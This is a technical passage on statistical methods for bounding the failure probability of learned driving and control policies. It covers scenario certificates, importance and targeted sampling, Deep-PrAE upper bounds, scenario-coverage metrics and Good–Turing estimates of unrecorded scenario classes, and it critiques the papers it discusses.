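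Prashant and Easwaran then collect 1,000 trajectories and fit two linear certificates to the compressed states. The first grows outwards from the initial states and gives a cautious estimate of the safe region, while the second shrinks inwards from the whole space and gives a generous estimate. They call the states between the two boundaries "tentatively unsafe". The program generates variations on these states, finds the initial states whose trajectories led to them, and trains the policy for another 100,000 episodes from those initial states. If the simulator can start from any state, an expert could start the policy directly in the tentatively unsafe states.

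Neither of the two test tasks involves driving. In Ant, a four-legged robot walks, and in CartPole, a cart balances a pole. Each certificate comes with a figure for the probability of a violation, and Prashant and Easwaran present the two figures as lower and upper bounds at 99.9% confidence. Retraining moved the bounds from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 on Ant and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 on CartPole. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole.

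Since more training of any kind might have helped, they also gave six other methods the same number of additional episodes:

| Second phase of training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States between the boundaries | 0.09–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.91 |
| PPO with some random actions | 0.22–0.48 | 0.77 | 0.19–0.52 | 0.83 |
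| Noise added to the motion | 0.12–0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12–0.51 | 0.62 |
| CoDE (generated environments) | 0.08–0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.97 |
| Genetic curriculum | 0.14–0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06–0.24 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.95 |

Ordinary PPO hardly improved its bounds on CartPole and worsened them on Ant, so the choice of training states mattered more than the extra episodes. The advantage was smaller over the best alternative, curriculum adversarial training, which makes the task gradually harder by working against the policy. Its lower bounds were the same, and its upper bounds were only 0.06 and 0.04 higher. The figures are averages over several training runs, but the table does not include the spread between runs, so a gap of that size may not be reliable.

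A safety claim depends on the interval's upper bound. Prashant and Easwaran judge the methods by the interval's width, but a dangerous policy can also have a narrow interval. Their method gives the lowest upper bound on both tasks, though that bound still allows violations in up to 18% of trajectories on Ant and 15% on CartPole.

### A missing term in the formula

The figures come from a simplified version of the scenario theorem. With m = k + d − 1, the short paper prints it as

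ε ≥ (1/N)(m + √(2m ln(1/δ)))

With one parameter and no violations, m is zero and so is the bound. One clean trajectory would then be enough to show that the policy never fails. The theorem itself gives 0.69% for 1,000 clean trajectories at 99.9% confidence, so a term appears to be missing. The full version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, states the theorem in full but then uses the same simplification. Solving the tail inequality for ε gives instead

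ε ≥ (1/N)(m + L + √(L² + 2mL)), where L = ln(1/δ) + ln C(k+d−1, k)

The printed formula lacks the separate L term and the L² under the root. It also omits the second part of L, which accounts for the choice of discarded trajectories.

This second omission can matter more than the first. In an invented example, 127 of 1,000 trajectories violate the limit and the certificate has 11 parameters. The printed formula gives an upper bound of 18% on the failure probability, but the full theorem gives about 25%. A Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the 127 violations is about 16%, and it is valid because whether a trajectory is safe does not depend on where the program draws its boundaries. To bound the overall failure probability, an assessor would do better to count failures and ignore the certificate. The certificate is useful for locating states where the policy is doubtful, which is how Prashant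 and Easwaran use it in training.

### Fresh samples after retraining

After the second phase of training, the first thousand trajectories no longer support a bound because they show how the old policy behaved. Running the new policy from the same initial states doesn't fix this, because the program used those trajectories to decide what to train on. In an extreme case, the policy could learn to handle only those thousand initial states and remain as dangerous as before everywhere else. A bound on the retrained policy therefore needs trajectories that had no part in its training.

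Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this rule into a training method for robots. The program trains a policy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a series of disturbances. Once the policy is safe in all of them, the program tests it on newly drawn scenarios. If any scenario leads to a violation or a lower reward than required, the program adds it to the training set, resumes training, and then restarts verification from scratch. The guarantee covers only the final policy that passes. When a policy passes, the program enlarges the range of starting states and repeats the process. If it can't find a policy that passes in the larger range, it goes back to the last policy that passed.

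Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1%, for which a fixed-size test would need 459 runs without a violation. Their policies passed on CartPole and on a simulated quadrotor. The standard reinforcement learning policies all failed, although their training had converged. Soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian cost limit violated the safety constraints in 2.6% of CartPole scenarios and 47.6% of quadrotor scenarios, even in the smaller range of starting states. Without the cost limit, the quadrotor figure was 8.6%, so the limit seems to have increased violations there. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Curcio and colleagues' method used up to 1,000 processor cores for about 14 hours on the quadrotor, while the baselines trained for about 10 hours on a single machine.

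Even with fresh samples, an unsafe version may pass by luck if there are enough rounds. A developer can allow for this in advance by giving round j a smaller share of the permitted error, such as δ/(j(j + 1)). These shares add up to at most δ, however many rounds there are. The tenth round would then need about 930 clean runs instead of 459, which is easy to do in a simulator.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, choose δ so small that repeating the test adds little to the chance of a false guarantee. They keep the controller fixed and shrink its supposedly safe region until a fresh sample contains no violations, which usually takes three or four rounds. For a simple model of a car avoiding an obstacle, they use ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, so the planning formula with d = 1 requires 75,683 samples per round. Even after a million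 rounds, the total chance of a false guarantee would be at most one in ten billion.

### Do the trajectories represent the road?

All these bounds apply to the distribution that produced the sample. In the full version of their paper, Prashant and Easwaran assume that trajectories sampled during training are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety.

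If no event differs in probability by more than Δ between the simulator and the road, the failure probability on the road is at most the simulated one plus Δ. If the simulator supports a bound of one in a million but Δ could be one in a thousand, the bound on the road is about one in a thousand. Showing that Δ is below one in a million would require a vast amount of road data, which the simulation was meant to avoid. The difference could come from a single omission, such as cut-ins on wet roads that the simulator never produces.

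The autoencoder doesn't fill such gaps, because it was trained on states the policy encountered and the new states it generates are variations on those. A certificate can also mislead in regions without data, because a flat boundary classifies every possible state as inside or outside, including unsampled ones.

Another assumption could remove dangerous cases. Prashant and Easwaran require every initial state to be safe, and the full paper suggests that a developer can drop an unsafe one from the sampling distribution during training. In driving, an episode might start just as another car cuts in 5 m ahead. If the policy can't handle this safely, dropping that start makes the assumption true, but the certificate no longer covers the situation. Retraining also changes the distribution, because it favours starts that lead to doubtful states. An assessor would need to know whether the final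 trajectories began from the original distribution or the new one.

Curcio and colleagues' trials show how a verified policy can fail when conditions change. Their two quadrotor policies passed verification after the first stage of training, when the range of starting states was still small. Neither completed a course of waypoints in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The final policies, which had passed verification over a much larger range, completed the course in that simulator and on a real quadrotor. The first-stage guarantees may have been correct for their own simulator and starting states. But the more detailed simulator had different physics, and the course probably also took the quadrotor into states outside the verified range, so the guarantee of at most a 1% violation probability no longer applied.

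## Can targeted sampling measure rare failures with fewer tests?

Even in a simulator, showing that a policy fails in fewer than one scenario in a million takes about three million clean runs, because hardly any of them contain anything dangerous. Targeted sampling runs dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur, then corrects the result for this oversampling. This can reduce the number of tests by a factor of thousands. But if the policy also fails in scenarios that the sampling hardly ever reaches, the estimate can be far too low and still have a small error bar.

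### Finding a failure is easier than measuring its probability

A developer needs examples of failure to repair a policy, and almost any example helps. Adaptive stress testing searches for them with a reinforcement learning program that controls the traffic instead of the car under test. At each time step, the program chooses disturbances, such as how hard another car brakes, and receives the logarithm of their probability in normal traffic as its reward. If the drive ends without a crash, it also receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the cars came close. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the program looks for the most likely way to make the policy crash. One violent manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, the same as the total for three independent manoeuvres with a probability of 1% each.

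An assessor needs to estimate θ, the failure probability per scenario, and finding one crash is of little help. The most likely crash may lie in a small failure region, while a larger region of individually less likely crashes contributes more to θ. If the search finds no crashes, there may still be failures in scenarios it didn't cover. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, consider such search methods easier to implement than formal verification but not rigorous.

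Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that targeted sampling reduced testing much more for finding a first failure than for estimating the failure probability. They trained policies by reinforcement learning in the racing simulator TORCS, on randomly generated tracks, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. For the median policy, random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a first failure and targeted search took five, a reduction of about 200-fold. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, took 750 targeted episodes instead of 11,000. This reduction was only about 14-fold because an estimate has to account for all the ways the policy fails.

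### Weighting the results back

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution q(x) that the assessor chooses, instead of the operational distribution Op(x). Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [Op(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The second integral is an average over scenarios drawn from q. The assessor can therefore run N of them and calculate

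θ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with w(x) = Op(x)/q(x)

The weight w is small for scenarios that the sampler makes more common and large for those it makes rarer. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repetitions, provided q is above zero wherever a failure can occur. Its variance, which Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, use to compare samplers for cut-ins, is

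Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [∫ I(x) Op(x)²/q(x) dx − θ²]

The variance is zero if q is the operational distribution restricted to failures. Every run then fails and has weight θ, so one run gives θ exactly. Building this sampler requires already knowing θ, but it is a target for practical samplers to approximate.

Suppose a policy fails in one scenario in 100,000, and a sampler raises the share of failures to one half without changing how often each failure occurs relative to the others. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 runs about 5,000 fail, and the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion runs for the same precision, which is 100,000 times as many. That ratio would be much smaller if failures were common, so the ratios reported in different studies don't show which method is better.

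### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method builds a sampler in rounds. In each round, it draws scenarios from the current distribution, ranks them by danger, and keeps the most dangerous few per cent. It then shifts the distribution towards those scenarios, using the weights so that likely dangers count for more than unlikely ones. After enough rounds, a large share of the draws are failures or near-failures. The method needs a graded measure of danger because it can't rank scenarios from a record of "crash" or "no crash" when none of them has crashed yet.

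In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied targeted sampling to six cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. They tested two learned driving policies, one of which used camera images. They counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds, even if there was no crash. In the scenarios generated by the learned sampler, other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. The sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous scenarios as ordinary sampling.

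Learning the sampler also takes simulation runs, which reduces this saving. For the policy without a camera, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn the sampler, then 100,000 runs for the estimate. The variance was 2 to 16 times lower than with ordinary sampling, so the final runs were equivalent to between 200,000 and 1.6 million ordinary ones. Since the whole procedure took 600,000 runs, it saved runs at the high end of that range but not at the low end. A net saving is more likely if a developer can reuse the sampler, and the settings O'Kelly and colleagues tuned on this policy did work on the camera-based one, with far fewer learning runs.

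Sarkar and Czarnecki make the sampler easier to interpret. They sort drivers who cut in into eight behaviour types, based on how much the drivers care about distance, time to collision and speed. Their program looks for the type most likely to cause a dangerous cut-in, then adjusts the driver within that type. They report speed-ups of 33% over the cross-entropy method and about 10,000-fold over ordinary sampling. The simulated test car followed a simple car-following rule, and the sampler controlled only two variables, the gap and the other car's speed.

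Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, without needing a new sampling distribution. If one scenario in ten brings the cars within 5 m, one in ten of those brings them within 3 m, and so on through six levels, the final probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each level, the program keeps the scenarios that got that far, makes slightly altered copies, and measures what share of the copies reach the next level. With 1,000 runs per level, this takes 6,000 runs. But every copy comes from scenarios kept at earlier levels, so the sample may miss a type of failure if no scenario leading to it was kept early on.

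Uesato and colleagues knew only whether each drive ended in a crash, so they used data from earlier versions of the policy, which crash more often. They trained a neural network on this data to predict f(x), the probability of a crash on track x. Because the same track doesn't always lead to a crash, the estimated crash rate has the lowest variance when tracks are sampled in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the probability of drawing track x in ordinary testing. The program draws an ordinary track and accepts it with probability √f(x), so it accepts 10% of tracks with a 1% crash risk and 1% of those with a 0.01% risk. Rejecting so many tracks adds little time because drawing a track is much faster than driving on it.

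This works if the final policy fails under similar conditions to its predecessors. It evidently did in TORCS, where 5 million ordinary episodes gave a reliable value for comparison. Replaying the starting conditions that caused failures during training was less reliable. For one of five policies that controlled a simulated humanoid, replaying them revealed no failures, although the policy could still fail. It had apparently learned to handle those starting conditions.

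### Changing only the critical moments

Weights become a problem when a scenario has many variables. Suppose a sampler changes each of 500 independent variables slightly, so that the average squared weight for each is 1.05 (1 would mean no change). The average for the whole scenario is then 1.05⁵⁰⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁰, and a few draws with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues, whose scenarios had about 500 variables, kept their sampler close to ordinary traffic partly for this reason.

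*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes another solution, the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. Other cars behave normally except at critical moments, when the sampler makes a dangerous manoeuvre more likely. Everything else keeps its natural probability, so it cancels out of the weight. If only three variables change, the average squared weight in the example above is 1.16.

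Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other cars to choose these manoeuvres. Their method removes uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a critical moment. The method applies the remedy suggested by Liu and Feng's argument about rare events to the traffic instead of the policy under test. Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a real car running the driving software Autoware on motorway and urban test tracks, with virtual cars around it.

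The developers report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic, without bias. They were estimating θ with a crash counted as the failure, which *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls the crash rate. The arithmetic for a one-in-100,000 event shows that such savings are possible. But the figure is the developers' own and describes the variance of the estimate in their traffic model, so multiplying it by the test mileage does not justify claiming millions of equivalent miles on real roads.

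More recent generators of dangerous traffic could also be used to estimate θ. With ADV-0, the 2026 training system, an assessor could weight each path by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by the probability with which ADV-0 chose it. The assessor would first have to freeze the path generator and record those probabilities. The crash rates in the ADV-0 study are not weighted this way, so they do not estimate θ.

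### When the sampler misses a failure region

Suppose a policy has two failure regions. Region A contains cut-ins followed by very hard braking and has probability 10⁻⁶ in real traffic. Region B contains gentler cut-ins on wet roads and has probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the true θ is 10⁻⁵. An assessor finds A first and builds a sampler that draws from A with probability 1/2 but from B with probability only 10⁻⁸.

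In 10,000 tests, about 5,000 land in A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that at least one test lands in B is about one in 10,000. The assessor will almost certainly report a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 1%, although the true value is ten times as high. Repeating all 10,000 tests would almost certainly give about the same answer.

The estimator is still unbiased. A draw in B would have a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸, or 900, and would raise the estimate to about 9%. This happens in about one of every 10,000 repetitions of the whole test, which is just often enough to make the average correct. The true standard error is about 90 times θ, but the assessor calculates it from a sample that lacks the draw with the huge weight. A 95% chance of reaching B would require 300 million tests with this sampler, compared with about 333,000 in ordinary traffic.

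A common precaution is to draw some of the scenarios from ordinary traffic. If 10% of draws do, q is always at least a tenth of Op, so no weight can exceed 10 and a single draw in B can no longer raise the estimate to 9%. But each draw still has only about a 9 × 10⁻⁷ chance of reaching B, or 0.9% over 10,000 tests, so the assessor would report 10⁻⁶ more than 99% of the time.

The cap on the weights does allow a valid bound on failures outside A. If none of the 10,000 draws fails there, the 3/ε rule limits the sampler's probability of such a failure to 0.03% at 95% confidence. Multiplying by the largest possible weight gives a limit of 0.3% in real traffic. This is 3,000 times the reported estimate and no better than the bound from the 1,000 ordinary draws alone. The targeted draws therefore measure failures in A precisely but provide almost no information about failures elsewhere.

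Retraining can make the problem worse. If the developer uses the failures in A to repair the policy, the old sampler may find no failures in its next 10,000 tests, even though θ has fallen only from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The sampler was built to target the old policy's weaknesses, which are the ones retraining is most likely to have fixed.

Arief and colleagues prove that a sampler can underestimate the failure probability in this way even with a single variable. In their example, a standard normal variable counts as a failure if it is above 5 or below −4.5. The total failure probability is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the lower region. A sampler centred on 5 reaches the lower region with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so its estimate settles at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 13 times too low. In a two-variable example with two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method underestimated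 the failure probability by about 50%, with an apparent error below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated it by 30–40%.

The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may contain a milder case. For the camera-based policy, they compared 50,000 targeted runs with 50,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the estimated number of failures per 100,000 scenarios, with standard errors:

| Time-to-collision threshold | Cross-entropy method | Ordinary sampling |
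|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The targeted estimate is lower in every row, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about two and a half standard errors. The four rows share many of the same failures, so they are not independent evidence, and chance could explain much of the difference. But a sampler that missed some failures would produce the same pattern, and its smaller error bars would make its estimates look better.

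### Counting everything that tests have not cleared

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* proposes Deep-PrAE, which is meant to overestimate the probability of failure rather than underestimate it. It calculates the total probability of all scenarios that testing hasn't cleared, instead of adding up only the failures found. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory from normal distributions to others with light tails, where the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast.

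The method assumes that the failure set is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if the policy fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in every variable. The braking formula for cut-ins has this property. At a gap of 7.6 m, if a test run is safe when the speed difference is 3 m/s and the other car brakes at 3.5 m/s², then every cut-in where neither value is higher is also safe. A safe run at 4 m/s and 2 m/s² likewise clears every cut-in at or below those values. Neither run covers a cut-in at 3.5 m/s and 3 m/s². By the formula it would be safe too, but the method counts it as a possible failure until a test clears it.

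The scenarios outside the cleared rectangles form an outer approximation of the failure set. They include all the failures and some safe scenarios, so their total probability is an upper bound on θ. If the assumption holds, a safe run can never clear any part of region B, so B remains in the calculation even if no test lands there.

The assessor still has to calculate the probability of this outer set, which is small and has an edge with many corners. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network on the test results to draw a smoother boundary. It then moves the boundary until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

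Next, the program finds the dominating points, which are the most probable scenarios in each part of the outer set. With normally distributed variables, it starts with the point in the set closest to the average scenario, measured in standard deviations. It draws a flat boundary through that point, sets aside everything beyond it, and repeats the search on what remains until nothing is left. Because the network is a known function, an exact optimisation program can find these points without relying on chance to reach each region.

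Finally, Deep-PrAE samples around all the dominating points and adds up the weights of the draws that fall in the outer set. This stage uses only the network, so it needs no further driving simulations. Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate falls below (1 − ε)θ with probability at most δ, and that the number of samples needed grows with a power of ln(1/θ) rather than with 1/θ. They call this a relaxed efficiency certificate because it protects against underestimates but allows overestimates.

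### The car-following experiment

Both papers test the method on a car that follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds. Every four seconds, the car in front changes its throttle or braking at random, which gives 15 normally distributed variables. A crash occurs if the gap between the cars falls below zero. The car behind uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed formula that sets its acceleration from its speed, the gap and the speed difference. Its maximum braking varies between experiments and is only 2 m/s² in one of them.

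Each method had 10,000 samples, and ordinary sampling produced no crashes. With maximum braking of 2 m/s², Deep-PrAE's smoothed boundary had 42 dominating points, while the rectangles alone had 5,644 and took four times as long to search. Deep-PrAE also calculates a lower bound by treating everything more extreme than an observed crash as a crash. The papers give the tightness of the bounds as 10⁻² for Deep-PrAE and 10⁻⁶ for the rectangles. If these numbers are the ratio of the lower bound to the upper one, Deep-PrAE's bounds still differed by a factor of about 100.

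Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of ordinary simulation. The bound would have a relative sampling error of around 1%, but it could be further than that from the true crash rate, which is unknown for this experiment. In a separate mathematical test with ten variables and a known answer, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times too high, which would be acceptable in a safety claim.

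A simple cross-entropy sampler and multilevel splitting both gave stable estimates of the following car's crash rate, but their estimates were lower than those of two better-equipped samplers. Since the better-equipped samplers' estimates could also be too low, Arief and colleagues conclude that the first two methods underestimated the crash rate. An assessor who had run only one of the first two would have had no reason to suspect that its estimate was too low.

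### Where the upper bound can fail

The guarantee depends on monotonicity, and the driving experiment provides limited evidence for it. Arief and colleagues plotted pairs of the first five variables while holding the others fixed and found the expected pattern, but they did not check all 15 variables together. Monotonicity might not hold when the car in front brakes more than once. If it brakes harder early on, both cars will be slower when it next brakes, so the second braking may be less dangerous. The method could then observe a safe run with hard braking throughout and wrongly classify as safe a milder sequence that ends in a crash.

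The problem is greater for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The Intelligent Driver Model uses a formula that makes it react smoothly to a shrinking gap, but a neural network may handle a cut-in at 5 m, which it practised often, and brake too late at 6 m. The method would then wrongly infer from one safe run at 5 m that 6 m is also safe, and its upper bound could be lower than the true failure rate. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to such cases, and suggest translating scenarios into different variables in which failures are monotone. An assessor would then have to show that the translation had worked, including in the rare scenarios where data are lacking.

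Having more variables makes the bound harder to tighten, even if monotonicity holds. In the theorem that limits how many safe scenarios the outer set includes, one error term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tests and d the number of variables. Halving that term takes about 2ᵈ times as many tests, which is 8 times for a cut-in with three variables and about 33,000 times for the car-following experiment with 15. With the 500 variables used by O'Kelly and colleagues, halving it is infeasible. The theorem describes a worst case, and the car-following experiment did better than it suggests, but neither paper tests the method on a driving problem with more than 15 variables.

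The number of dominating points can also grow with the size of the network. In a five-variable example where failure lay equally far from the average in every direction, a network with 10 hidden units gave 49 dominating points and one with 20 gave 153. The larger network produced a tighter bound. The cross-entropy method's estimate for this example was still too low with 75 separate centres.

The theory also requires the probability distribution of every variable and the direction in which each becomes more dangerous. This requirement is reasonable for the gap, the speed difference and the braking in a cut-in, where engineers could also check monotonicity on a fine grid of simulated runs. For a policy that drives from camera images, the scenario also includes the colour of the other car and the position of the sun, and neither has an obvious direction that is more dangerous.

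## What does scenario coverage say about the remaining risk?

Deep-PrAE bounds the risk by counting every scenario that tests have not cleared, but it works only with a few variables, and the direction in which each becomes more dangerous must be known. Developers more often report scenario coverage, the share of a defined set or space of scenarios that their tests or recordings have reached. The meaning of 100% coverage depends on what the developer counted. To estimate risk from coverage, an assessor also needs to know how often each scenario occurs and how often the policy fails in it.

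### Ranges, volumes and classes

The simplest coverage measures divide each parameter into ranges and count the ranges that tests have reached. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes scenarios by five parameters and reports 100% coverage of one, the approach angle, because its about 1,000 scenarios reached all eight of that angle's ranges. Eight well-chosen scenarios could have done the same. If all five parameters had eight ranges, there would be 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and 1,000 scenarios could reach at most about 3% of them.

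*WM-Cov* (2026) also counts pairs, such as a type of behaviour with a type of failure, because failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. This is a clear improvement, but a crash may happen only when three conditions occur together. Tests could include each pairing of close cut-ins, hard braking and wet roads without ever combining all three.

Another approach, in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022), treats scenarios as points in a space with one axis per parameter. Each test represents a small volume around its point. Coverage is the number of different tests the car has passed, divided by the number needed to fill the whole ODD. This ratio rises only when the car passes a test, whereas a count of the parameter ranges tested can also rise when the car crashes. But someone has to decide how much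 volume one test may represent, and a neural network that copes with a gap of 5 m may still fail at 6 m.

The share of the scenario space that tests cover also doesn't show how often those scenarios occur. Gaps of 5 to 10 m take up 13% of the range from 2 to 40 m, but they made up about 59% of the recorded cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars. Tests that covered only the other 87% of the range would therefore leave out most real cut-ins.

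Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, count classes of scenarios instead. Their tree branches by features such as road type, manoeuvre, other road users and weather, and each permitted combination of features is one class. The tree rules out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a road with a single lane. They ran 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA and treated each vehicle in turn as the car of interest, which gave 113,767 short stretches of driving. The coverage depended on which features they included:

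| Features included | Classes reached |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

All five figures come from the same 1,104 hours of driving. With all features included, 3,702 of about 5,000 classes never appeared. Some of these may be impossible in practice, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of real combinations.

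### What 100% meant for the highD recordings

A scenario database stores examples from recorded traffic that engineers can use to build tests. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tested several ways to measure how well such a database covers an ODD and the recordings behind it. They used highD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six sites on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated one and sorted the events around it into ten classes. This produced about 237,000 scenarios, including 102,308 of following a car at steady speed, 2,992 cut-ins and 819 merges into an occupied lane.

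They also gave the scenarios 18 tags, which describe the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in class C with tag L, the tag coverage is

Coverage(n) = average over all L and C of min(n, N(L, C)) / n

With n = 10, coverage was 100%, meaning each of the 180 combinations of class and tag had at least ten examples; the rarest had 12. With n = 100, coverage is about 97%, based on the published counts.

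None of the 18 tags describes rain or darkness, so the database could reach 100% coverage without containing any cut-ins on wet roads. de Gelder and colleagues suggest taking the tags from the description of the ODD, and a separate set of tags for weather and lighting would expose this gap. The experiment also involved no automated car, so its 100% coverage describes the recordings and doesn't measure how safely a policy would drive in these scenarios.

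A second measure is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that matched the ten classes, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding the class "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. The researchers point out that two classes, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also reach 100% but provide almost no useful information. False detections can raise the figure too.

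The third measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 m ahead. It was much lower when vehicles behind were included, which matter if a policy tends to brake abruptly.

If vehicles were missing from the recordings, none of these figures would be lower. De Gelder and colleagues call this a lack of completeness and leave measuring it to future work.

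### From coverage to a bound on risk

The link between coverage and risk is the sum that Zhao and colleagues use in their paper on scenario-based testing, where Opᵢ is a class's share of real scenarios and θᵢ the policy's failure probability within it:

θ = Σ Opᵢθᵢ

The classes must not overlap and must together cover the whole ODD. Schallau and colleagues assign each stretch of driving to exactly one class, so theirs don't overlap, but de Gelder and colleagues' classes do, since one car can overtake while another cuts in.

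Nobody knows θᵢ exactly, so an assessor replaces it with an upper bound uᵢ from tests. In a class without tests, the policy might fail every time, and the only bound that needs no further assumption is 1. Suppose the tested classes hold 99.9% of real driving and the policy fails in at most one in a million of their scenarios. The untested classes hold the other 0.1%. The overall bound is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 10⁻³

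Nearly all of the bound on the remaining risk comes from the untested scenario classes. Running a billion more tests in the tested classes would leave the bound at 10⁻³. The true risk may be far lower, since the policy may well handle most of the untested scenarios, but the tests provide no evidence of that.

The formula also limits how much a rare class can add to θ, so a class that makes up one in ten million scenarios adds at most 10⁻⁷, even if the policy always fails in it. Plain coverage, however, counts every class equally. When Schallau and colleagues combined road layout with other road users, 15 of about 365 possible classes accounted for 75% of the simulated driving. A developer who tested only those 15 would report 4% coverage, or 75% if classes were weighted by frequency.

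Even with classes weighted by frequency, bounding the average failure probability θ class by class can take far more tests than bounding it directly. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes and the target for θ is 0.1%. If the assessor bounds every class at 0.1% and wants all the bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, each bound can have a 0.05% chance of being wrong. Each class then needs ln(1/0.0005)/0.001, or about 7,600, clean tests, which makes 760,000 in total. About 3,000 clean tests drawn at random from all driving support the same bound on θ at the same confidence, but they don't limit the failure probability in every class as the larger programme does.

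### How much driving belongs to classes nobody has recorded?

An unrecorded class has no measured frequency, so an assessor has to estimate the share of all unrecorded classes together. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If s classes appear exactly once among n records, the estimated chance that the next record belongs to a new class is

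U ≈ s/n

With 12 classes seen once in 10,000 records, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Removing one record at random shows why it works. The record's class disappears from the data only if that record was its sole example, which has probability s/n. The estimate therefore measures how often a record's class is absent from the rest of the data. If the policy could fail in every unrecorded scenario, the unrecorded classes would add about 1.2 × 10⁻³ to the bound on θ.

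But the 0.12% estimate may be too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proves that s/n is, on average, at least as high as the true share. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common software defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true share 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of individual samples, so s/n is not an upper bound at any useful confidence level, despite the paper's title.

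*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the estimate can be as large as about 0.62/n. For 10,000 records, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. A 95% bound based on this worst case would be about 3.6%, or 30 times the estimate. The error is probably much smaller when only 12 classes appear once, but an assessor would need a bound that accounts for this. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the method to decide when to stop a search, warns that using the method alone can end the search too early. If no class appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, although new classes may still exist.

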